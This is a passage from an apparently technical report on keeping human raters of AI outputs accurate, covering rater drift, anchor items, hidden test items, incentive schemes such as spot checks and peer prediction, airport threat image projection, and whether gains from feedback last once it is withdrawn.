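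Nine of the 18 passed the attention checks. The worker with the temporary lapse failed only one check in ten, which isn't surprising, since a lapse of 20 pictures will contain about one check. Comparing the two halves of a session can also miss a lapse that straddles the middle. Finding short lapses requires measuring accuracy over short runs of items, although this makes each estimate noisier.

Expert work can also vary during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. They also describe an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' drafts became less like the final reports over each working day, with a partial recovery around lunch that was smaller towards the end of the week. This pattern fits fatigue, although similarity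 to a final report isn't the same as diagnostic accuracy.

The CIFAR-10H figure shows that a rater with a good overall record can still do poorly for half an hour. It isn't an estimate of how many raters of AI outputs tire, because sorting pictures of cats and trucks is much easier than checking a long answer about tax law.

### Examiners who change from day to day

Essay marking offers better evidence on severity. In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2000), Congdon and McQueen studied 16 raters who marked writing by 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. Two raters marked each piece, and the raters re-marked the first day's pieces at the end. Using a many-facet Rasch model, Congdon and McQueen found that ten of the 16 raters were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. A single severity correction for each rater would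 have been wrong on many days.

*Rater Effects on Essay Scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) examined the marking of England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. It found no significant general trend towards harsher or more lenient marking, but individual raters' severity varied over time, and raters tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

These results are compatible, because some raters can become harsher while others become more lenient, leaving the average unchanged. An organisation that tracks only its raters' average score would miss these individual changes. An organisation that only compares raters with one another, as the Rasch model does, would miss a change they all share.

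### Criteria that change during grading

Written criteria can change meaning because raters learn what they want by reading outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use a tool that helped them write criteria for a language model's outputs and grade examples. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to add criteria when they met unexpected kinds of failure and to reinterpret existing ones to fit what the model tended to do.

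A study of nine people using one tool can't show how common this is, and the models were from 2024. The mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model, though. A guideline that forbids "unsupported claims" may seem clear until a rater sees an answer that cites a real page for something the page only implies.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured how consistent two of the researchers were as judges. The two read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers, without knowing the source, and marked the ones that annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, so each judge had 80 hidden repeats.

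The first judge gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the second to 67. Most of the changes look like noise. A drift in severity should push more labels one way than the other. The first judge changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away.

Yet the second judge found 5.6 per cent of the 2026 phrases annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, with no trend within either batch. The repeats could not have revealed this jump, because each item was repeated within the same batch. Repeating items from the first day on the second would have tested for it directly. The jump may not be real drift, since a test for a trend across the whole sequence was not significant ($p = 0.07$).

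The first judge's overall rate hardly moved, from 11.5 to 11.6 per cent, but the kinds of phrases this judge found annoying may have changed. In the first batch, sentences with "we" as the subject made up 17 per cent of the annoying uses and 12 per cent of the acceptable ones. In the second batch, these figures were 41 and 13 per cent. The judge had reported becoming more alert to some uses, and the second batch came after the team had analysed the first. Zamaraeva and colleagues scanned about 640 patterns, so this one could be a coincidence, although it appeared again in a later set of phrases.

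There is no right answer to how annoying a paper is, and the judges were researchers who expected to find recent papers more annoying. The study is useful mainly for showing that people's idea of what counts as a fault can change even when the rate of faults stays steady.

Some changes to the criteria are improvements, so forbidding them all would be a mistake. It is better to record each change as a new version of the guideline, as Huang and colleagues did with reference answers, and regrade a sample of old outputs under it. Without the regrading, nobody can tell whether a rise in faults came from the model or the guideline.

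### When faults become rare

Raters can also change their standard because the outputs have improved. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested the underlying idea with coloured dots. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue side. For some participants this share then fell in stages to 6 per cent, and they began to call purple dots blue. According to a commentary from FEE, an American educational foundation, the published graph shows that people came to call a dot blue 50 per cent of the time when they had earlier done so 25 per cent of the time. Participants who kept seeing equal numbers of blue and purple dots showed no such change.

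The researchers found the same pattern with less trivial judgements. When threatening faces became rare, participants saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they objected to innocuous ones. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) mentions that the effect persists even when people receive instructions or incentives to resist it. It also mentions other findings that suggest the effect depends on social context.

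Later work supports the basic result. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports two experiments that reproduced the colour effect. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people counted milder symptoms as mental illness when clear symptoms were rarer, though the effects were small.

The explanation has become more specific. Levari returned to the subject in a 2022 paper, which PhilArchive lists under the title *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. Range-frequency theory, which dates from 1965, holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among those items. If these count equally, then

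$$\text{judged badness} = \tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}F,$$

where $R$ is the item's position from best (0) to worst (1) and $F$ is the share of recent items that are better than it.

If an answer is halfway between the best and the worst, and half of recent answers are better, its judged badness is 0.5. If the model improves until 90 per cent of answers are better, while an occasional terrible one keeps the extremes in place, the same answer's judged badness rises to 0.7. According to the theory, mixing more poor answers back into the work should reduce the effect, because $F$ would fall again.

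Raters could therefore underestimate a model's progress during training. Suppose 30 per cent of an early version's outputs are clearly faulty and 20 per cent are borderline. Raters fail all the clearly faulty outputs and a quarter of the borderline ones, or 35 per cent in total. In a later version, only 10 per cent are clearly faulty and 20 per cent are still borderline, but raters now fail half of the borderline ones. They fail 20 per cent in total, when under their old standard they would have failed 15 per cent, so the measured improvement is 15 percentage points instead of 20. Labels from the two periods would also conflict if developers combined them, because raters would have passed similar borderline outputs more often in the earlier period.

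Changes in raters' severity should affect choices between two outputs less than they affect scores. To compare scores for an old model and a new one, it is safer to have raters judge both models' outputs in a mixed order, without knowing which model produced each one.

Rare faults can also make people more lenient. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, describes the usual finding that people miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. In a breast cancer screening programme, for example, perhaps one image in 200 shows cancer. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) points out that rarity can bias judgement in either direction, and that feedback after each judgement can affect the direction.

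A plausible reason is that people learn from feedback how rare the targets are. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake identity documents, found that explicit feedback shifted people's threshold for calling a document fake when genuine and fake documents were unequal in number. Its data do not show that feedback stops people missing rare fakes. Raters who receive constant feedback on an improving model might therefore start to accept faulty outputs, while raters without feedback might become stricter. Nobody in these studies was rating AI outputs, so an organisation should watch for both changes, particularly when it stops giving feedback.

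### Clinicians who stayed close to the standard

Some long-running programmes find little drift. Barwick and colleagues followed mental health practitioners in Ontario who used the Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale (CAFAS) to score how far a child's problems disrupted daily life. The scale has eight subscales for the child, each scored 0, 10, 20 or 30. After a two-day workshop, practitioners had to score ten written cases and agree closely with reference scores. The researchers asked 315 practitioners from workshops run by the province's training team and 140 trained by their own organisations to score ten more cases after one year and after three.

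Among the 315, total scores had an average correlation with the reference of 0.990 at certification, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. The other group's figures were almost identical. On individual subscales, average correlations across both groups and all three occasions ranged from 0.885 to 0.998. Correlations for self-harm declined, while those for problems at school rose.

This is good evidence that the practitioners could still rank written cases, but weaker evidence that their scores stayed at the right level. If they had started giving every child a score 10 points lower on a subscale, the correlation on that subscale would not have changed. The average signed difference from the reference would have revealed this, but the published results give only correlations.

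Averages can also hide drift by individual practitioners. After one year, the average correlation on the behaviour subscale had fallen from 0.953 to 0.885 among the 315 practitioners, and the standard deviation across them had risen from 0.06 to 0.17. This pattern fits a minority drifting badly better than it fits everyone drifting slightly.

Drop-out may make the results look further better than they should. The group of 315 had shrunk to 193 after three years, and the group of 140 to 32. People who were confident in their scoring may have been more willing to do another exercise, which would make the remaining practitioners look steadier than the original group. All 315 also completed the one-year exercise, compared with 61 per cent of certified practitioners outside the study, so this group was probably unusual from the start. Drop-out could also have biased the results in the other direction,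 because the people who left the larger group had more education than those who stayed.

The practitioners also knew they were being tested, and they judged written cases like those they had trained on. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reliability was 0.90 on such cases and 0.66 on real case data. Ontario also required certified raters to complete annual refresher exercises, so the results do not show what happens when checking stops.

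### Watching for a rise in errors

An organisation with a steady supply of test items doesn't have to wait a year to look for drift. The cumulative sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, updates a running total after every item. Suppose a rater normally gets 10 per cent of test items wrong and the organisation wants to know if this rises to 20 per cent. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds

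$$\ln\frac{0.20}{0.10} = 0.69.$$

A correct answer is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it changes the total by

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.90} = -0.12.$$

The total starts at zero and never goes below it. The organisation raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which in this example is 2. Here is a run of 18 test items:

| Items | Result | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Both right | 0 |
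| 3 | Wrong | 0.69 |
| 4–8 | All right | 0.09 |
| 9–10 | Both right | 0 |
| 11 | Wrong | 0.69 |
| 12 | Right | 0.57 |
| 13 | Wrong | 1.26 |
| 14–15 | Both right | 1.02 |
| 16 | Wrong | 1.71 |
| 17 | Right | 1.59 |
| 18 | Wrong | 2.28: alarm |

The next six correct answers cancel the single error on item 3, but the four errors between items 11 and 18 come too close together for correct answers to cancel them fully.

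The floor at zero stops a good record from hiding a recent decline. Without it, a rater who had completed 500 test items at the normal error rate would have a total of about −18. If their error rate then doubled, the total would take more than 400 further items to return to zero.

With a threshold of 2 and a starting value of zero, the chart takes about 32 items on average to raise an alarm once a rater's error rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. If the error rate stays at 10 per cent, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 180 items. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, and the right compromise depends partly on how many test items the organisation can provide.

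This chart counts all errors alike. To detect whether a rater has become stricter or more lenient, an organisation can keep one chart for faulty outputs that the rater passed and another for sound outputs that the rater failed. Detecting a change in how the rater understands a criterion may require separate charts for different kinds of output, although each chart will then receive fewer items and take longer to show a change.

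A drift alarm doesn't prove that the rater has changed. If the organisation has just added harder test items, a steady rater will make more errors.

### Telling the rater from the outputs

Anchor items distinguish changes in a rater from changes in the outputs. They are outputs that the same rater judges again after some time, mixed with new work. Their quality can't have changed, so a consistent change in their scores must come from the rater or the rating conditions.

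Suppose a rater's average score for new outputs rises from 4.0 in March to 4.6 in June. The rater also scored the same anchors in both months, and the anchors' average rose from 4.0 to 4.4. If the same shift applies to the new outputs, 0.4 points of the increase come from the rater becoming more lenient and 0.2 from better outputs. Without the anchors, the developers would have attributed the full 0.6 to better outputs.

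The anchors need to include good, middling and poor outputs, because a rater who has started using less of the scale will score the poor ones higher and the good ones lower, and their average could stay at 4.0. The anchors should also cover the main kinds of output, since a rater who has started to reward length will score long anchors too high relative to short ones.

Anchors without reference answers can show that a rater's scoring has changed, but not whether it has improved. A rater who gives an anchor a 4 in March and a 2 in June may have become too harsh, or may have noticed a false claim that they missed the first time. Leaving enough time between the two judgements helps, because otherwise the rater may simply remember the earlier score.

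A common alternative is to have a second person judge some of the work. In *Good role models?* (Deinzer, Shankar-Subramanian and colleagues, 2021), trained observers coded videos of parents brushing their teeth. Before they started, the observers had matched existing codings closely, with intraclass correlations of at least 0.9. Second observers later coded ten randomly chosen videos, which showed that the person coding brushing movements had drifted. Another observer then had to recode the movements in every video.

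Double coding worked there, but disagreement between two people doesn't by itself show which of them has drifted, and two people who drift together will continue to agree. Congdon and McQueen had examiners mark the first day's essays again, which compares each examiner with their own earlier standard. This avoids both problems but requires judging some work twice.

Old anchors eventually become less useful. A set made from last year's model may contain clumsy sentences and obvious mistakes, while the current model makes mistakes in fluent prose that take checking to find. A rater could stay steady on the old set and still drift on the new outputs. The organisation can introduce new anchors gradually, having raters judge them alongside the old ones before retiring the old ones, so that it always has a fixed point of comparison.

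## Hidden test items and how raters respond to them

Drift charts need a steady supply of outputs with known answers, and anchors work best when the rater doesn't notice them. Hidden test items meet both needs. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The organisation draws items from a pool that already has reference answers.
2. It mixes them into the rater's ordinary work, at unpredictable intervals and in the same format.
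3. It compares the rater's verdicts with the reference answers.
4. Depending on the score, it pays a bonus, issues a warning, retrains the rater or excludes them from the work.

Raters usually know about the last step, and that knowledge changes how they work.

### Measuring, motivating and teaching

Organisations want test items to measure raters, motivate them and teach them, but these aims conflict. For measurement, the items should look like ordinary work, and raters shouldn't know which ones they are. For motivation, raters have to know that tests exist and that failing them has consequences. Teaching requires revealing the answer, after which the item no longer measures that rater's accuracy. A rater who has just read a correction about Florey and Chain will get the Nobel question right next time, but the second result will show only that they remember the correction. If they mention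 it to a colleague, the item may be useless for measuring the colleague too.

Teaching and measurement also need different test items. A hard, unusual item may teach a rater a lot, but a test full of such items would underestimate the rater's ordinary accuracy. Strong incentives can lead to overestimates, because a rater who suspects that an item is a test will take more care over it than over other outputs.

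A reasonable compromise is to keep two pools of test items and show raters the answers to only one. The organisation has to prepare more reference answers, but it can teach with the first pool and still use the second for testing.

### What makes effort pay

Suppose careful work on an item costs a rater 10 cents' worth of effort and raises the chance of a right answer from 50 to 90 per cent. The organisation pays 2 dollars for each right answer on a test item and a flat rate for everything else. If a share $p$ of items are tests and the rater can't tell which, effort pays when

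$$p \times (0.9 - 0.5) \times 2 > 0.10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 0.125.$$

The organisation therefore has to check more than one item in eight. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) give the general rule behind this calculation in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their main example is students grading one another's work, and they mention that a grading system of this kind had already worked well in a large class over three years.

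The share of items the organisation has to check depends heavily on how much effort improves accuracy. If a rater lacks the skill for the task, so that effort raises accuracy only from 50 to 60 per cent, the organisation has to check more than half of the items. Wrong reference answers also weaken the incentive to make an effort, because they sometimes reward a guess and penalise careful work. With 5 per cent of references wrong, the required share rises from one in eight to about one in seven.

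Careful work is harder to reward when faults are rare. If one output in ten is faulty, a rater who is always right will be only ten points more accurate than one who passes everything without reading, so the organisation would have to check half of all items to make careful work worthwhile. It could instead make half of the test items faulty. A rater who passed everything would then score only 50 per cent on the tests, and careful work would be worthwhile once more than one item in ten was a test. The test scores would no longer match accuracy on ordinary work, so the organisation would have to calculate that accuracy from the hit and false-alarm rates.

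Spot checks, in which the rater judges an ordinary output first and an expert judges it afterwards, allow a different solution. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, proved that experts have less work if the chance of a check can depend on the grader's verdict. In the example with one faulty output in ten, and with experts who are always right, they need to check only slightly more than half of the "fail" verdicts and one in 18 of the "pass" verdicts, which is about 10 per cent of the outputs instead of 50. Since the rater earns the reward only on checked items, finding a fault pays much better than passing an output. A rater who fails everything gains nothing, because most of those verdicts are wrong.

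### Paying raters to agree with one another

Every check needs a trusted verdict. Peer prediction avoids this need on the unchecked items by rewarding raters for agreeing with one another. This encourages a rater to be careful if the other raters are careful. But if the others all pick the longer answer without reading it, a rater can match them even more reliably, and with no effort, by doing the same.

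Gao and colleagues proved that every general-purpose scheme that relies only on raters' reports has this weakness. Raters can see an essay's length or grammar at a glance, and no one can tell from the reports alone whether they agreed about the essay's quality or its length. Gao and colleagues then compared peer prediction combined with spot checks to spot checks with flat pay for unchecked items. Under fairly natural conditions, every general-purpose scheme they knew of needed at least as many checks as flat pay did.

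The earlier sum shows why. Let the organisation replace the flat pay on unchecked items with 20 cents for matching another rater, and suppose that everyone else picks the longer answer, which is right half the time. A lazy rater always matches. A careful rater matches only half the time and loses an average of 10 cents on each unchecked item, on top of the 10 cents of effort. The condition becomes

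$$0.8p > 0.10 + 0.10(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 0.22.$$

The agreement payments have raised the share of items that must be checks from 12.5 to about 22 per cent. A weaker goal is to make raters better off if they all take care than if they all pick the longer answer. That would require checks on about 16 per cent of items, but no rater would gain by being the first to start taking care.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute how general this result is. They rate a peer-prediction scheme by the share of tasks that would have to be spot-checked to motivate raters equally well. In one simulation, 50 raters each judged 50 tasks, and their pay depended on how many other raters they outscored. When raters made a moderate effort, simply rewarding them for matching each other's answers worked better than checking 60 per cent of tasks. More elaborate schemes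 were equivalent to checking slightly under half. All the schemes did worse when raters made little effort, because a rater's score then depended on matching other raters' noise.

According to Xu and colleagues, the two sets of results differ because Gao and colleagues assumed that the size of the reward was fixed, that pay was added up item by item, and that all lazy raters saw the same low-effort signal. The first two assumptions are restrictive, since an organisation can change its rewards or pay raters by rank. The third seems realistic for raters of AI outputs. In the simulation, less effort meant more random answers, but real raters in a hurry are likely to favour the same fluent answer. Xu and colleagues concede this, giving the example of raters who judge how authoritative a response sounds because that is easier than judging whether it is true. They mention a proposed fix that also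 pays careful raters for predicting the lazy answers, but it assumes that careful raters know what the lazy ones see.

### Raters who adjust to the test

The one-in-eight calculation assumes that a rater cares only about average pay. If so, the organisation could use fewer test items by raising the reward. With 20 dollars for each right answer on a test item, testing one item in 80 would be enough, and a careful rater would still earn an average of 22.5 cents per item in rewards. But the rewards would be rare and large, and most people prefer a steadier income, so the organisation would have to pay more for them to accept the risk.

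Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, built raters' dislike of risk into a principal-agent model of preference labelling. Economists use such models when an employer can't see how hard an employee is working. The company announces a base payment and a bonus, and the rater then chooses how much effort to make. The company estimates that effort from $n$ test items and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The model measures how much the bonus still depends on luck, because the company has to compensate the rater for that risk.

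If a rater's effort is fixed and high enough to pass comfortably, the chance of failing a test by bad luck should shrink exponentially with the number of items. If a 25-item test wrongly fails such a rater 10 per cent of the time, a 100-item test would do so roughly once in 10,000 times.

A longer test with the same pass mark lets raters who dislike effort try less hard. Suppose the pass mark is 80 per cent. On a 50-item test, a rater needs an accuracy of about 90 per cent to have a 99 per cent chance of passing. On a 500-item test, 84 per cent is enough for the same chance. The company can restore the old standard by raising the pass mark to about 87 per cent, but a rater with 90 per cent accuracy is then only three points above the mark instead of ten, which removes much of the benefit of the longer test.

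Liu and colleagues prove that when the company sets the contract to keep effort at the level it wants, the remaining luck falls only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}.$$

By this formula, going from 25 to 100 test items divides it by about 2.4. They also show that no contract of this kind can guarantee a faster rate in general. The result assumes an idealised rater who knows exactly how effort affects the chance of a bonus, while real raters have only a rough idea. It is still a good reason not to expect too much from ever longer tests. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred test items in practice.

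### Choosing the items

Liu and colleagues draw two criteria for test items from their model. The answer should be certain, because if thoughtful people split evenly on an item, the result can't distinguish a thoughtful rater from one who is guessing. The item should also match ordinary items in format and kind of material, so that raters treat it the same way.

To find such items with little effort, they use a reward model to score both responses in each pair, then select the pairs with the most lopsided predicted preferences as candidates for expert review. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the existing label on more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs with the most lopsided predictions.

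This selection probably favours easy items, which will catch a rater who clicks at random but not necessarily one who misses a false claim in fluent prose. The method could also repeat old mistakes. A reward model that has learned to favour confident writing might give the answer crediting Fleming alone a much higher score, and the existing labels might match. Experts have to catch such cases in review before they become reference answers.

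The experiment in the same paper compared realistic test items with instructed ones, which contain an explicit order such as "Please select Response 2". Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each judged which of two responses was safer for nine prompts, two of which were test items. Half the participants got realistic test items, and the other half got the same two prompts with an instruction added. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both right. The other seven prompts also had fairly clear answers, so they served as a measure of ordinary accuracy:

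| Type of test item | Ordinary accuracy of those who got both right | Ordinary accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic items separated good raters from poor ones better, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by about four points, which is less than a third of one question per person, and chance could easily produce that in groups of 45. The table also shows only how well the items sorted raters, not whether either kind made them more careful.

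Another reason to distrust instructed items is that they measure whether people notice an instruction, and a rater can be good at that without being good at judging responses. In one item, the prompt asked how to use social media to hurt an ex-partner, and a sentence added at the end told participants to choose the response that gave harmful advice. Someone who compared the two responses carefully but skimmed the end of the prompt would have picked the safer one and failed.

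### When raters recognise the tests

In *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018), Checco, Bates and Demartini showed that crowd workers can recognise reused test items by pooling what they have seen. Randomising the items or generating them by program did not prevent this. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by the same researchers, attributes this weakness to the limited number of test items.

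A larger pool of test items helps, but only up to a point. If there are 50 items and each rater sees 20 of them, two raters will have eight in common on average. With 2,000 items, most pairs will have none in common. But if 100 raters share what they have seen, each of the 2,000 items will have come up once on average. The pool therefore has to grow with the workforce, and the organisation has to retire items after a limited number of uses. Replacements should come from varied sources, because items made the same way may resemble one another.

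Spot checks almost entirely avoid the problem of raters recognising tests, because nobody chooses which outputs to check until the raters have given their verdicts. But each check takes new expert time, while a reference answer in a pool can be reused for many raters.

Checco and colleagues report that workers in the experiment who knew which items were tests spent more time on those but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. This is encouraging about raters' motivation, although people under heavier time pressure might behave differently. However, if raters give the tests extra time, their test scores will probably overstate their accuracy on everything else.

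### Revealing the answer after each test

An organisation can also tell raters that an item was a test as soon as they have answered it. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tried this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers drew a box around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. The score was the average overlap between their boxes and the reference boxes, with zero for each face they missed. Workers couldn't tell beforehand which images were tests, but after submitting one they saw the reference boxes beside their own, how many faces they had missed, and how many of their boxes matched nothing.

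The researchers gave separate groups of workers different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| No test items | 73.7% |
| Test items at the start only | 75.5% |
| One test item for every four ordinary images | 75.5% |
| Frequent test items at first, then fewer | 75.7% |
| One for every four, with a bonus for good work instead of a warning | 74.7% |
| Improved design | 79.3% |

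Warnings and bonuses did not significantly change each other's effects. The schedule of test items made little difference to average quality overall, but quality fell as workers completed more images if they had no test items or had them only at the start. It stayed steady when the tests continued. The schedule with gradually fewer tests kept quality steady with 11 tests in a worker's first 100 images, compared with 20 on the regular schedule, and after that only about one image in 20 was a test.

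The improved design used the schedule in which tests became less frequent over time. It also showed workers their running accuracy at the top of the screen and offered bonuses at two levels. Anyone who failed a test got another one straight away, and the system excluded workers who failed three in a row and had a low average. The combination clearly worked, but we can't tell from the study which part was responsible.

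It also can't show how much anyone learned. Excluding poor workers raises the average even if nobody improves, and many workers in the groups with test items left after a few images. The researchers welcomed this as a sign that the checks were putting off people who did not want to be checked. Losing those workers may be fine for an organisation that only needs good labels, but for one that wants to train its existing raters, the gain of 5.6 points probably overestimates what feedback can do.

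Money alone did not have the same effect. Paying workers in advance for the number of faces in each image gave an average overlap of 69.1 per cent, and a low base payment with a bonus for each correct face gave 59.5 per cent. Both averages were lower than that of the group with ordinary pay and no test items. One likely reason the bonus group did poorly is that workers did not trust a stranger to pay them afterwards.

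Missing a face in a crowd is mostly a failure of attention, and checks should reduce that kind of error most easily. They would help less when a rater can't follow a proof. The feedback was also unusually informative because it showed exactly where each missed face was. Raters of AI outputs would need equally specific feedback, such as a mark on the sentence that contains a false date.

### Threat images in airport luggage

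Airport security has used hidden test items with immediate feedback for decades. Real weapons are so rare in luggage that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them, and nobody could tell how well they did it. Threat image projection solves this by adding a prerecorded image of a weapon or other threat to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales say the principle is older than airport screening, and cite a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

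Hofer and Schwaninger explain that the screener gets a message after catching a projected threat, missing one, or raising an alarm when none was projected. The last message doesn't mean the bag is safe, since the screener may have found a real weapon. Raters are in a similar position when they object to an ordinary output, because nobody can tell them at once whether they were right.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write that many airports use the system to measure screeners' performance. Hofer and Schwaninger carried out two studies of when the data are good enough to assess an individual, and they strongly recommend combining many results. A screener who catches 80 per cent of threats in the long run can easily catch as few as six or as many as ten of the next ten.

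Results combined across many screeners can also show how performance changes during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of projected threats at airport checkpoints in which performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time to prevent such declines, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how performance changes over time. Raters who spend hours reading long answers may have similar lapses, and test items spread across the day would help find them.

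Projected threats also make threats more common, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. Similarly, if 2 per cent of a rater's ordinary items were faulty and every tenth item were a faulty test item, the share of faulty items would rise to about 12 per cent. QinetiQ claims in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that the system also improves motivation and vigilance. QinetiQ is a contractor that has supported the British scheme for over 20 years, so its claims need independent support. A high score on projected threats is weak support, because screeners might be worse at finding real ones.

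The method partly avoids the conflict between teaching and measuring. A screener who learns that they missed a knife can be shown the same knife the next day in a different bag, at a different angle to the other contents, and will still have to find it. The closest equivalent for AI outputs is to plant a known type of error in a new output each time. A rater who has learned about one false attribution would then have to find another in an unfamiliar answer, which tests whether the lesson carried over.

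Both methods depend on the planted item looking natural. QinetiQ reviews the projected images for quality and consistency, and planted errors should be reviewed the same way. If the altered sentence differs in style from the text around it, raters can learn to spot the edit without checking the claim.

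## What happens when feedback or checking is withdrawn

Airport screeners see fake threats projected into their X-ray images for as long as they do the job. Raters of AI outputs will mostly have to work without such help, because each correction requires a reference answer. A rater is dependent on feedback or checking if their accuracy holds only while it continues.

Some raters rely on corrections as a guide and never learn to judge without them. If a rater becomes 0.1 points more lenient each working day on a seven-point scale, and each evening's feedback removes half of the accumulated error, the error settles at 0.2 points before each correction and 0.1 after it. The rater therefore looks accurate while the feedback lasts, but twenty working days after the feedback stops, the scores are 2.1 points too high.

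Other raters can judge well without feedback but try less when nobody checks their work, like candidates who look things up only for the qualifying test. These raters need a reason to keep trying, rather than the practice at judging alone that raters who rely on feedback need.

### The share of the gain that lasts

To measure dependence of either kind, an organisation needs a rater's accuracy before, during and after the feedback. The share of the gain that the rater keeps is

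$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{during}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

If accuracy is 60 per cent before feedback, 80 per cent during it and 70 per cent afterwards, the rater has kept 10 of the 20 points gained, or 50 per cent. This figure would exceed 100 per cent for a rater who kept improving after the feedback ended.

This share is hard to measure precisely because it is calculated from three estimates, each with its own error. With 200 test items in each period, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate of one half runs from about 11 to 89 per cent. Narrowing it to ten points either way would take roughly 3,000 items per period, so pooling the results of many raters makes more sense than calculating a share for each one.

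Practice can also distort estimates of how much of the gain from feedback lasts. Suppose raters' accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent with feedback and falls to 70 per cent after it stops, so that half the gain appears to last. If a comparison group that never gets feedback improves from 60 to 65 per cent through practice alone and stays there, feedback added only 15 points, and five of them, or a third, remain.

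A retention test is a measurement made after feedback has stopped. An immediate test, given a few minutes later, mostly shows whether people can do the task without feedback. A delayed test, given at least a day later, also shows whether they remember what they learned.

### The guidance hypothesis

Most research on reliance on feedback comes from researchers who study how people learn movements. Their best-known theory is the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter set out in 1984. According to Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, it predicts that feedback helps learning when people use it to reduce errors but harms learning when they rely on it.

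*More Feedback Is Better than Less* (Fujii, Lulic and Chen, 2016) explains how constant feedback is supposed to harm motor learning. People who are corrected after every attempt have little reason to attend to what they see and feel as they move, so they struggle when the corrections stop. Attempts without feedback force them to use their own senses and to connect what they feel with earlier corrections. Constant feedback may also make people correct errors too small to matter, which makes their movements more variable.

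The theory therefore predicts that people who get feedback after every attempt will do better during practice than people who get it less often, but worse on a later test without feedback. An organisation could then find that the raters who did best during training did worst afterwards.

*Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) describes a 1995 golf-putting experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen. One group heard the result of every putt. Another heard it only when a putt missed the target distance by more than 10 per cent. The group with constant feedback did best in practice, but the group that heard only about larger errors did best on both the immediate and the delayed test.

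Winstein and Schmidt's 1990 paper, another frequently cited test of the theory, had mixed results. Marschall and colleagues calculate that, among 58 learners, those who got feedback on half their attempts finished 0.67 standard deviations ahead of those who got it on every attempt. But they also cite the paper's first experiment as one of several in which constant feedback did no harm.

### What the movement experiments add up to

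Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies and found that reduced feedback lowered accuracy during practice by 0.21 standard deviations compared with constant feedback. It then raised accuracy by 0.15 on immediate tests and 0.22 on delayed tests, though only the delayed gain was statistically significant. They did not trust this apparent sign of the predicted reversal, because adding three studies with no effect would have reduced the delayed benefit to below 0.2, their threshold for even a weak effect.

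They had good reason to think such studies existed. They had to exclude another 44 relevant papers that left out too many of the numbers needed for the calculation. For delayed tests, 15 of the 25 included studies supported the hypothesis, compared with only 4 of the 23 excluded ones. Researchers seem to have reported their results more fully when they supported the hypothesis.

The reversal also appeared only in simple laboratory tasks, not in sports movements, and the benefit on later tests was clearest when people had practised more than 90 times. Marschall and colleagues suggest that some of the drop on immediate tests may occur because people who have always practised with feedback find its absence unfamiliar, not because they failed to learn. This disadvantage may fade once they get used to working without feedback.

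A larger analysis, *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2022), found even less support. It combined 75 comparisons covering 2,228 participants. Reducing feedback had no significant effect during practice, on immediate tests or on delayed tests, and the effect did not change significantly between these stages. Results varied a lot between studies, and none of the factors the researchers examined explained the variation.

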